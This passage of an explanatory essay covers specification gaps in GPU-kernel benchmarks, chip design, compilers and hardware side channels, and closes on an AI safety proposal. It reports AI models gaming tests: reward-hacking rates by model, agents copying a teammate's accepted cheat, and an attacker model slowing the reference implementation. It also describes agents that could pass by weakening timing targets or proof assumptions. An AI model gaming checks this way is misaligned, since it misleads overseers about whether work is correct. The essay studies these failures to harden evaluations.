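| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates of three models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight. None of these figures is specific to kernels, and a model's rate can change with its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

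### What the repairs achieve

Testing kernels on varied inputs catches both those that exploit the test and those with unintentional bugs. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted nine bugs of a kind that language models make and added 15 correct kernels as controls. All nine faulty kernels passed a test at one fixed size. Tests with varied sizes and number formats caught all nine and passed all 15 controls. Because Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment does not measure how often models make them.

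One of the bugs is in softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The kernel works on blocks whose length is a power of two, so it pads a list of three numbers with a fourth. The padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum, but the kernel uses 0, which adds exp(0) = 1. For the list (0, 0, 0), it therefore returns shares of 1/4 instead of 1/3. A list of 256 numbers needs no padding, so the bug doesn't affect the result. The bug showed up in 13 of 30 random tests when awkward sizes were included, but in none of 10 tests with regular sizes.

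Some of Sarkar's other examples are less convincing as criticism of existing benchmarks. One faulty kernel omits a factor of one half and so doubles its outputs. KernelBench's tolerance is 1% or tighter, so its tests should catch this error at almost any size.

After Zhang and colleagues corrected the baseline and varied the input values, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models inspected the code and both flagged the same six kernels as suspected cheats. The researchers judged four of the six to be real cheats. When they removed the test inputs from the prompt and regenerated those kernels, the cheats disappeared.

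Repeating a test can catch kernels that behave differently between runs. Li and colleagues found one that was correct on its first run and badly wrong on the second and third. But their tests missed a kernel they had planted, which returned an outdated stored result.

One easy check is to compare a kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. In Scaling Intelligence Lab's example, an H100 multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the chip can do that during the arithmetic, so any result faster than 0.14 milliseconds is suspect. The check would catch the ReLU shortcut, but not a kernel that skips a tenth of its work or calls a library. It would also flag the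 all-zero kernels, which are correct, if someone calculated the limit from the operations listed in the task.

Static checks search the code for forbidden calls. Li and colleagues tested one such scan on 56 faulty kernels, most of which openly called Nvidia's libraries, the pattern the scan was designed to catch. It accepted only one of them, while the other five validators they tested accepted between 39 and 56. On faulty kernels from existing collections, the same scan accepted 49%.

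Cheating needs to be caught earlier when it happens during training, because rewards can reinforce it. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write kernels over several attempts, starting with a small model that often copied the PyTorch code. If every honest attempt at a task fails, only the cheats earn a reward. Training methods of this kind commonly weight each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single success in 16 attempts gets a weight of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. *Kevin* switched to a stronger starting model, which still left the hard operations to PyTorch, so it gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators. *CUDA-L1* recommended making the timer wait for every stream. Li and colleagues found no timing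 violations in 241 CUDA-L1 kernels, but their check also missed a planted kernel that hid work on another stream.

The largest measured improvement comes from Zhong and colleagues, who automated harness repairs. One language model attacks the harness, a second patches it, and a solver confirms that honest solutions still pass. An attacker that could read the harness found an exploit that outside attackers had missed in 49 attempts. The exploit located the PyTorch implementation in memory and slowed it down, producing a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

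The researchers then tested the patched harness with stronger models. With hints drawn from published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 62% to 0%. Without hints, it fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%. The trial used one matrix-multiplication task, though the 100 single-operation tasks share its harness. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times, so the trial would have missed a cheat that claimed a believable twofold speedup.

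The patches were also too strict at first. The solver for KernelBench was a fixed reference solution that never used the standard function for loading custom kernels. The patches blocked that function, and the final harness rejected every honest solution the researchers tried. After they relaxed two of the defences, the harness accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked every attack.

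### Correct in the test, fragile in use

A hardened harness gives a more trustworthy score, but a kernel can earn its score honestly and still fail in production. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to compute a variance, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It used the formula

variance = (mean of the squares) − (square of the mean).

Computing variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is correct in exact arithmetic and needs only one pass through the data. With rounding, the result can be wrong when the two terms are large and nearly equal. For 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 the variance is 0.67, but both terms are about 100 million, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the formula gives 0. GPT-5.5's kernel was accurate to within 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs, the error reached 0.236. The kernel contains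 no trick, and the test measured its accuracy on the standard inputs correctly. To rule out this error, the specification would have to give the range of values the kernel must handle.

The score also omits memory use. GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch in 28% of cases, which can crash a program already near its memory limit. A kernel that is fast on one GPU may also not be fast on other hardware. *KernelBenchX* (2026), which tested kernels for 176 tasks on six GPUs, treats correctness, efficiency and consistent performance across GPUs as separate barriers.

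Many good kernels work for only one input size, and Zhang and colleagues accept this as normal engineering. Such a kernel is safe if it checks the size first and runs general code for any other size, like the conditionally correct programs that superoptimizers produce. GPT-5.5's ReLU submission had the same structure, but its shortcut depended on the input having no negative numbers, and it checked only the size. Checking for negative numbers would mean reading the whole input, which takes at least 1.3 milliseconds on the H200, about half the minimum time for ReLU itself.

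## Automated chip design

Software also does much of the design of the chips that run these kernels. Engineers write code that describes a chip's behaviour, one program turns the code into logic gates, and another places the gates and wires. Each program searches for a small or fast result, and engineers check its output before moving on. *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) cites an estimate that such checking takes over 70% of hardware development resources.

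### From code to layout

Chip designers usually write in Verilog or VHDL, two languages for describing hardware. Their code, called *register-transfer-level* (RTL) code, specifies how the values stored in the chip change at each clock tick. A synthesis tool converts the RTL into a network of logic gates. A place-and-route tool then arranges the gates and wires on the silicon, and a factory makes the chip.

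| Stage | Check | What a pass establishes | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | Simulation | The code behaves correctly in the runs tried | Signals are digital, and the expected results are right |
| RTL | Formal proof | A stated property holds in every state the model can reach | The property and the conditions on the inputs are right |
| Gates | Equivalence check | The gates compute what the RTL does | The RTL is right, and gates act as pure logic |
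| Layout | Timing analysis | Signals arrive on time at the temperatures and voltages checked | The manufacturer's delay figures are accurate |
| Layout | Layout rules | Shapes are wide enough and far enough apart to manufacture | The rules cover what can go wrong in the factory |
| Finished chip | Electrical tests | This chip works in the conditions tried | Other conditions give no trouble |

Wang (2026) stresses in *Between Spark and Silicon* that engineers cannot substitute one kind of verification result for another. A proof about the RTL does not show that signals in the finished layout arrive on time, and a layout that meets every timing requirement may still send the same data twice.

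Timing analysis calculates, for each path between two storage elements,

slack = time available − time the signal needs.

If the clock ticks every 1,300 picoseconds and a signal takes 1,388 to arrive, the slack is −88 picoseconds and the chip may store a wrong value. Designers track the worst violation and the total across all late signals.

Passing the checks before manufacture does not guarantee a working chip. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which respondents reported success with first silicon for only 14% of chip projects. The figure is rough because they judged their own projects and a vendor sponsored the survey.

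### Don't-cares

A *don't-care* is an input or state for which a circuit's specification accepts any output. Suppose a motor has a forward button and a reverse button, and a mechanical lock stops anyone from pressing both at once. A circuit must switch on the power when only one button is down. The specification omits the case where both are down because the lock prevents it.

| Forward | Reverse | Required output | OR gate | XOR gate |
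|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | either | 1 | 0 |

Both gates meet the specification, but an OR gate normally takes fewer transistors, so a synthesis tool that minimizes circuit size picks it. If the lock later breaks and someone presses both buttons, the OR gate runs the motor, whereas the XOR gate would have stopped it. An equivalence check accepts either gate because it ignores the open row. A table with n open outputs allows 2^n circuits, and the tool chooses among them by size or speed alone.

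Fern measured how much this freedom saves in a processor for elliptic-curve cryptography. The processor's RTL had 538 don't-care bits. Setting all of those in the main module to zero made the module 8% larger.

Many of the bits could safely stay open. Fern built two copies of the circuit that differed only in one don't-care bit d, and used an equivalence checker to look for a case in which their outputs differed. If x stands for the inputs and stored values, the bit is harmless when

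∀x: F(x, 0) = F(x, 1).

The checker proved this for 231 bits. Another 35 could definitely affect an output. The remaining 272 could do so only from states that the chip might never reach, and a second tool showed that 39 of these never affect an output. Fixing the 35 enlarged the main module by 0.04%, and fixing the uncertain ones as well brought the increase to 1.8%. A designer can therefore fix these bits and keep most of the savings.

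### Unwanted behaviour in unspecified cases

Designers leave far more behavior unspecified than the don't-cares they write down. For example, a component's output may have no specified value in the many clock cycles when no other component is using it. Fern and Cheng (2015), in *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing*, showed that someone with access to the design could add circuitry that leaks secret information only in such cases. The chip would still meet its specification, so it would pass functional verification. Earlier research had looked for malicious circuits that stay inactive until a rare event, but these could be active often. If the added circuitry were already in the RTL, the gates would reproduce it and still pass an equivalence check.

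They find such gaps by applying mutation testing to the chip design. If a small artificial change alters a signal that an outsider could observe but makes no test fail, the tests do not check part of the visible behaviour.

Fern describes a trial on a serial communication controller that came with a mature commercial suite of 80 tests. Of 1,183 artificial faults, 110 passed every test. Seventy-eight of these changed neither an observable signal nor the record of which functions the tests had exercised, so they were probably harmless. That left 32 for an engineer to inspect, which Fern ranked by how many observable bits they changed, for how long, and in how many tests.

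Four of the highest-ranked faults were enough to reveal unspecified behaviour on the data bus and a mistake in the interrupt checks. After Fern added a rule about when the bus output may change, the tests caught the bus faults and a leak that Fern had planted as an example. But the method only samples possible changes, and Fern notes that nobody has a good way to tell when the sample is large enough.

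In this research, a person adds the unwanted circuit on purpose. A leak would not improve an ordinary synthesis tool's score, and the extra gates would usually make it worse.

### Rowhammer

Sometimes the property missing from a specification is physical. The logical specification of a memory chip requires that reading an address return whatever the computer last wrote there. Dynamic memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. In an effect called *Rowhammer*, opening one row many times between refreshes can drain charge from the rows beside it, which may flip bits that no program has written to.

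Yoongu Kim and colleagues, who published the effect in 2014, caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, which came from three manufacturers. As few as 139,000 accesses to a row were enough to cause errors, and in the worst module about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. The modules had passed their makers' functional tests, which did not repeatedly access one row in this way.

Engineers designed these memory chips without AI, under pressure to fit more memory into the same space. Cells that are closer together disturb each other more. The specification did not limit how strongly one row could affect another, so density improved at the expense of isolation.

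According to *GPUHammer* (2025), the number of accesses needed to flip a bit in CPU memory has fallen over time. To prevent these flips, manufacturers added circuits to DDR4 and DDR5 memory that detect busy rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers found access patterns that evade them. Newer designs count the accesses to each row. Attackers do not always need to run their own program on the machine. In *Thunderhammer* (2025), Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues flipped bits in DDR4 memory from devices plugged into a Thunderbolt port. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites a 2026 attack on DDR5 and three from the same year on graphics memory.

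The usual logical model of memory treats cells as independent, so a better logical proof would not have prevented Rowhammer. To catch it, a checker would need a model of how charge moves between cells, and researchers are still trying to reconcile such models with their measurements.

### AlphaChip's proxy cost

AI methods now take part in several stages of chip design. The best-known, Google's AlphaChip, decides where to put a chip's *macros*, which are large components such as blocks of memory. It places them one at a time on a grid and learns from a score for the finished arrangement. Engineers using commercial tools may wait up to 72 hours for a full evaluation of one layout, and the training needs tens of thousands of examples. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, therefore used a quick substitute:

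reward = −(wirelength + λ · congestion + γ · density).

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest parts of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points each wire must connect and adds the rectangle's width and height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the rectangle is 4 grid cells wide and 5 tall, so the estimate is 9. The formula does not include timing or power, which Mirhoseini and colleagues expected to improve as wires became shorter.

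The researchers then used a commercial tool to complete and measure the layouts of five blocks from Google's AI chip, the TPU. AlphaChip's worst timing violation was smaller than the human designers' on all five blocks, and its wires were shorter on three.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study they later revised, tested how well the proxy predicts such final measurements. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, an open-source processor, in a 7-nanometre technology. They compared the layouts' order by proxy cost with their order on each final measure, using Kendall's rank correlation:

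τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, the proxy orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly. The table also includes correlations from their earlier study of the same processor in an older 45-nanometre technology.

| Final measure | Correlation, 45 nm | Correlation, 7 nm | Pairs in the right order, 7 nm |
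|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| Worst timing violation | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| Total timing violation | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | −0.010 | 0.058 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, an unrelated proxy would typically give a correlation within about 0.13 of zero. The 7-nanometre timing results are therefore indistinguishable from chance, but the wirelength and power results probably reflect a real relation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on this proxy "is not a sound physical design strategy".

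In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) interpret the 45-nanometre figures as showing a "weak but positive correlation" between proxy cost and every measure except area, which they treat as a fixed limit and do not optimize. They object that their critics included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, for a single design in an old technology. The revised study used a newer technology but kept a similar cut-off of 1.0. Such a cut-off can hide a proxy's ability to separate bad layouts from decent ones. But an optimizer ends its search among the decent ones, where the proxy seems to give almost no guidance on timing.

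Layouts from different methods can come out in nearly the reverse of the proxy's order. Cheng and colleagues' results for BlackParrot, a larger processor, in the 45-nanometre technology include these:

| Who or what placed the macros | Proxy cost | Total timing violation | Wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,013 ns | 28.9 m |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 1,487 ns | 33.2 m |
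| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 356 ns | 23.1 m |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 322 ns | 25.9 m |

AlphaChip and simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer harmful changes as it goes on, both optimized the proxy. On BlackParrot, they had the lowest proxy costs but the worst timing. BlackParrot is an extreme case, but on Ariane in the same technology, Cadence's tool had one of the highest proxy costs and also the worst timing.

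### Whether AlphaChip beats older methods

Optimizing a weak proxy could still produce good chips if engineers use a more accurate tool to pick the best of several layouts. The wider dispute is over whether AlphaChip does better than the alternatives.

Goldie and colleagues say the critics' first study crippled AlphaChip by not pre-training it on other chips, using 26 processes to collect experience instead of Google's 512, and stopping training too early. For the revised study, Cheng and colleagues started from Google's own pre-trained model, raised the number of processes to 256 and doubled the recommended training. Simulated annealing still produced shorter wires in seven of nine test cases, though AlphaChip had less total timing violation in six. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the larger designs. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing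 as annealing.

Google's evidence for AlphaChip comes mainly from its own chips. In a blind 2020 study, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip cut wirelength by 3.2% compared with human experts over ten blocks of one TPU generation, and by 6.2% over 25 blocks of a later one. *Nature* investigated complaints about Google's 2021 paper and let it stand with an addendum.

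The critic Igor Markov remains unconvinced and told Communications of the ACM that AlphaChip is "not better than annealing". Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Outsiders cannot rerun tests on confidential TPU designs. The open tests are easier to check but may not represent Google's chips. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still describes the link between the properties of a placement and final chip quality as an open problem.

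A poor proxy threatens the chip's speed and power more than its logic, because AlphaChip moves components without changing what they compute. Timing analysis can reject a layout that is too slow. AlphaChip's search never tests a physical chip, so it could not find a useful quirk of the silicon by trial and error, as Thompson's search did. Neither Goldie and colleagues nor Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes a commercial chip that passed its formal checks while depending on an unspecified physical property. However, companies have little reason to publish such a case, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that none exists.

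### AI that changes the circuit itself

Other systems change the circuit itself, so they need some assurance that it still computes the right answer. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, a system from Nvidia, built this into the search. PrefixRL designs *prefix circuits*, which include the adders that processors use for arithmetic. The hard part of fast addition is working out the carries. For any stretch of digits, let g mean that the stretch produces a carry by itself, and p that it passes on a carry from below. A higher stretch H and the stretch L just below it combine as

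g = g_H or (g_L and p_H),  p = p_H and p_L.

The grouping does not affect the result, just as (1 + 2) + 3 equals 1 + (2 + 3), but it does affect the circuit's speed and number of gates. A designer can combine four digits one after another in three steps, or combine two pairs at the same time and then combine their results, which takes two steps.

PrefixRL constructs only legal arrangements of this kind, and a synthesis tool measures how large and fast each one is. Its adders were up to 16.0% smaller than existing designs of the same speed for 32-bit numbers, and up to 30.2% smaller for 64-bit numbers. The search cannot make an adder smaller by making it incorrect, provided the rules for legal arrangements and the synthesis tool are right.

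Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite ordinary code in an evolutionary search. In 2025 the company announced that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Google's chip designers checked that the circuit's function was unchanged, and the synthesis tools later found the same saving independently. Checking can be harder for software. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer reviews the best program before it enters the library, because automatic equivalence checking for such code remains an unsolved problem.

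A radio circuit's behaviour depends on the shape of its metal parts, so engineers cannot determine by logic alone whether it works. In 2024 researchers led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University trained a neural network to predict how patterns of metal affect radio signals, then searched for patterns with the desired effect. Many of the resulting patterns look random to an engineer. The team made and measured some of the chips. These measurements test the real physics, but only for those chips under the conditions in the laboratory.

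### Agents that write hardware code

Language-model agents now write RTL, run the design tools and revise their code based on the results. Simulation is still the usual test of success. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026), for example, counts a design as successful if its final version passes a public set of functional tests, and uses open-source tools to estimate the design's size and speed.

According to Wang, Synopsys claims that agents can speed up one route to validated RTL by as much as 50 times. Wang cautions that the speedup applies to only part of a chip project, and that benchmarks for such agents do not show that the agents can produce working chips.

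An agent that can edit the checks as well as the design has easier ways to pass. It could meet a timing target by lowering the required clock speed. It could also make a failing proof succeed by adding assumptions that exclude the counterexample, much as some synthesized controllers met their specifications by making the assumptions false. Wang proposes letting the agent read the test results but not change the requirements, assumptions or acceptance rules. Changing any of those would need separate approval from the design's owner.

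Wang also warns against reusing old results after a small edit. Changing one line that controls a widely connected signal can alter the timing across much of the layout. Even if the new logic is provably equivalent to the old, engineers would still have to repeat the timing analysis.

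## Correct programs that leak secrets

A proof that two programs give the same output does not cover how long they take to run or what data they leave in memory. An attacker can sometimes use the timing or the leftover data to recover a password or an encryption key, even though every output is correct.

### The key that stayed in memory

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a function that reads a secret key, uses it and then overwrites it with zero. The overwrite protects the key in case an attacker later reads the program's memory. But it is also a *dead store*, a write whose value the program never uses. The GCC compiler deletes dead stores by default when optimization is on, so the compiled program does slightly less work but leaves the key in memory.

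Researchers have formally proved that removing dead stores is correct, and this example doesn't involve undefined behaviour. To explain how the proof can hold while the key leaks, D'Silva and colleagues describe a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst picks a run of the optimized program, and the compiler writer must find a run of the original that produces the same observations. The optimization is correct if the compiler writer can always do this, and can also do it with the two programs swapped.

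The usual proofs of compiler correctness assume that an analyst sees only the values that enter and leave a function, and that the function's local variables vanish when it returns. Under those assumptions, the analyst cannot tell the optimized program from the original. On a real machine, old values stay in memory until something overwrites them. An analyst who can read that memory can tell the programs apart, because the optimized one leaves the key where the original always left a zero. The same proof method would have exposed the leak if the model had included leftover memory.

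Other standard optimizations have similar effects. Inlining, which copies a function's body into the code that calls it, can keep a password in active memory much longer. Code motion can load a secret before the program has checked that it is running in a trusted environment. Programmers can use special wiping functions, such as Microsoft's SecureZeroMemory, or mark a variable `volatile`, which tells the compiler to preserve accesses to it. D'Silva and colleagues report that both programmers and compiler writers have made mistakes with `volatile`. Compiled code that followed the source step by step would be safer but could run about five times slower.

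### Compilers that undo constant-time code

Running time can also reveal a secret. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. An attacker with an accurate enough timer can find the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Without the timer, there are about 209 billion passwords to try.

Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, in which secrets affect neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it uses. To choose between x and y according to a secret bit, the code first turns the bit into a mask m of all ones or all zeros. It then computes

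(x AND m) OR (y AND NOT m).

The program performs the same steps for either value of the bit. But a compiler may recognize the formula as a choice and replace it with a branch, which gives the same output.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers introduce such leaks. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran each program with different secret keys and compared the branches taken and memory addresses accessed. Of 5,716 compiled binaries, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one such memory access. The affected libraries included HACL*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of these leaks.

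The researchers tried to exclude leaks already present in the source code but may have counted some anyway. They may also have missed leaks because they recorded only eight runs per test. They did not establish how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit. The library versions date from March 2023.

Newer compilers can make the problem worse. Geimer and Maurice (2025) found in *Fun with flags* that LLVM 18 added leaks to two BearSSL library routines that LLVM 12 had compiled safely. They traced most leaks in their tests to a few optimization steps. Turning those steps off removed all the leaks the compilers had introduced into constant-time source code, with little loss of speed. A future compiler could still add a new step that causes leaks.

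Programmers could also tell the compiler which choices to protect. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a built-in function that keeps a choice between two values free of branches through every stage of compilation. The function does not yet cover other operations, such as arithmetic. The proposed change was still undergoing automated tests in May 2026, according to LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026).

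### Why checking each run is not enough

One run is enough to tell whether a program sorted a particular list correctly. But whether a program keeps a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different, so a checker has to compare runs.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use sets to express the difference. A run is a *trace*, or sequence of states, and a system T is the set of all its possible traces. An ordinary property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it when T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* **H** is a set of acceptable systems, so the system satisfies it when T ∈ **H**. A limit on average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because no single run determines whether the average is acceptable.

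Another example is *noninterference*, a standard definition of secrecy. In its original form, it requires that removing every command given by users with high security clearance would not change what users with low clearance observe. Some common versions are weaker. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues point out that current tools allow a program to leak secrets through whether it finishes.

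Refinement preserves ordinary properties because it only removes traces. If T ⊆ P and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ⊆ P. Refinement does not always preserve hyperproperties, because removing traces from an acceptable system can produce an unacceptable one.

A system with one secret bit h and one public output is enough to prove this. The specification allows the output to be 0 or 1, whatever h is. Let O(h) be the set of possible outputs for a given h. An observer learns nothing about h from the output's possible values if

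O(0) = O(1).

| System | O(0) | O(1) | Keeps h secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | yes |
| Always output 0 | {0} | {0} | yes |
| Always output 1 | {1} | {1} | yes |
| Output h | {0} | {1} | no |
| Output the opposite of h | {1} | {0} | no |

All four programs refine the specification, because the specification always allows both outputs. The specification satisfies the secrecy condition but the program that outputs h violates it, so refinement doesn't always preserve secrecy. The leak can't be detected from a single run. For example, if h is 0 and the output is 0, the program could be the one that outputs h or the one that always outputs 0.

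*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) calls this the Refinement Paradox and proposes a stricter kind of refinement. It tracks the set of values that the secret could still have, as far as an observer can tell, and forbids shrinking that set. Under the specification above, the set is {0, 1} whatever the output. The program that outputs h shrinks it to a single value, so it no longer counts as a refinement.

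Morgan's rule lets programmers refine one piece of a program without rechecking the rest, but only by assuming that observers see every intermediate value of the public variables. Suppose a program copies a secret into a public variable, sets the variable to zero, and then sets it to any value. Setting it to zero is a dead store, so a compiler may delete that step. "Any value" includes the one already there, so the compiler may delete the last step too, which leaves the secret in the public variable. Morgan's rule therefore treats the secret as leaked as soon as the program copies it.

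Another approach is to strengthen the secrecy condition. Clarkson and Schneider discuss *observational determinism*, which requires that any two runs keep looking the same to a public observer if they start out looking the same. Removing runs cannot create a pair that violates this condition, so refinement preserves it. In the table, only the programs that always output 0 or always output 1 meet it. The specification itself does not, because it allows different outputs for the same secret.

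### An email server that follows its specification

In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026), MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala gives the example of an employee asking an email server for a list of messages. The specification allows any order, so the server can save time by returning the messages in the order they are stored on disk. But the server could also choose an order based on the contents of the boss's inbox and still meet the specification. Ten messages can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, enough to encode the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about the boss's mail.

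A leak could also arise without anyone intending it. Suppose all users share one disk, and each new message goes into the first free slot. The employee has a message in slot 5, and slots 1 to 5 are full. If the boss deletes the message in slot 2, the employee's next message goes there and appears first in the list. Otherwise it goes into slot 6 and appears second. The employee can therefore tell from the order whether the boss deleted something.

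A specification can close this leak by requiring the newest message first. But the server might still take longer to answer when the boss has more mail. In Chlipala's last variation, the answer and the total time are the same in both cases, but the server writes to memory on a different schedule. A spy who rents space on the same cloud machine might detect the difference.

### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks through shared hardware that have worked on real processors. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does to the registers and memory, but generally not how long it takes or what it leaves in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and executes the instructions on that path before the branch is decided. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results.

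Suppose a program checks that position i is inside an array, reads the byte there, and uses that byte to pick an entry from a 256-entry table. An attacker first supplies valid positions, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a position outside the array, where a secret byte has the value 83. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the 83 and loads entry 83 of the table. When the check fails, the processor undoes the changes to the registers.

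By the manual's rules, the program never read the secret. But entry 83 is still in the cache, so an attacker who times reads of the table can learn that the byte was 83. The processor followed its published instruction-level behaviour throughout, so a proof that it implemented the manual correctly would still hold unless the proof also covered timing or the cache.

### Putting timing into the specification

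*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) describes the standard way to specify constant-time behaviour. A *leakage trace* records every memory address a program uses and every branch it takes, but not the values it reads or writes. Any two runs of a deterministic program with the same public inputs must have identical leakage traces.

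That condition is too strict for some ordinary programs. A login program that prints "hooray" or "wrong" has to reveal whether a password was correct, so someone has to decide what leakage is acceptable. Conoly and colleagues give a specification that lets the leakage trace depend on the username and on whether the password matched, but on nothing else about the password.

Leakage traces also depend on assumptions about hardware. *FreeSBee* (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) tested a door opener that decrypts incoming codes. Its original multiplication routine ran 144 times per decryption and stopped early if one input was zero, which happened in about one in 256 runs. About 43% of decryptions therefore included at least one early stop. The paper used a modified compiler to remove the branch, then calculated the shortest and longest possible decryption times under six models of the processor.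 The table gives these times in thousands of clock cycles.

| Timing model | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline, uniform memory | 64.1–105.6 | 200.1 |
| Memory speed varies by region | 154.4–251.7 | 475.2 |
| The same, with an instruction cache | 56.9–84.0 | 144.5–148.7 |
| The same, with a data cache | 142.7–335.5 | 452.0–556.1 |
| Multiplication always takes 5 cycles | 18.9–36.2 | 67.3 |
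| Multiplication takes 2 to 7 cycles | 18.9–38.5 | 63.8–69.6 |

The hardened program runs in constant time under three models but not under the other three. A range of possible times does not prove that the secret causes the variation, but measurements on a real processor suggested a link. Ganz and colleagues then changed the table lookups so that each one touches every cache line. They judged the final program safe on statistical evidence, though its cycle count still varies between runs.

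### Compilers proved to preserve secrecy

A compiler can turn a constant-time source program into machine code that is not constant-time, so some researchers prove that a compiler preserves the property. Conoly and colleagues proved this for an existing compiler that translates Bedrock2, a language similar to C, into machine code for RISC-V processors. They did not have to change the compiler.

The difficulty was that compilers need some freedom. For example, the source language does not specify where in memory a temporary array goes, so the compiler must choose an address. That address appears in the leakage trace, so an unrestricted compiler could leak a secret by basing the address on it. Conoly and colleagues require the address to be a fixed function of the leakage trace so far. The compiler can use any such function, and the address will depend only on information that has already leaked.

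Their first version of this rule mistakenly left the chosen addresses out of the trace. If a program created two arrays in a row, the function received the same trace twice and had to return the same address for both. The researchers fixed this by adding each choice to the trace.

They also had to choose how much freedom to give the compiler. Their stricter contract can protect anything the program outputs, including a printed memory address, but it rules out some reordering of instructions. The looser contract allows more reordering but protects only what is in the leakage trace. Both contracts cover only programs that eventually finish, and the proofs extend only down to machine code. Since the trace does not record what a processor does after a wrong prediction, a processor vulnerable to Spectre could still leak the secret.

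### Choosing once from a menu

Chlipala generalizes this approach into a proposal for AI safety. People would define a menu of safe, deterministic behaviours, and a system would choose one and keep to it, so it "gets to surprise us exactly once". Chlipala suggests testing such ideas on a verified compiler that repeatedly improves itself, and calls the menu the closest thing the post can offer so far to a reusable principle for alignment.

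For the email server, let e be the employee's inbox and b the boss's. Each item g on the menu M gives a response that depends only on e. The proposal requires

∃g ∈ M ∀e, b: server(e, b) = g(e).

The order of the symbols matters. The weaker condition

∀e, b ∃g ∈ M: server(e, b) = g(e)

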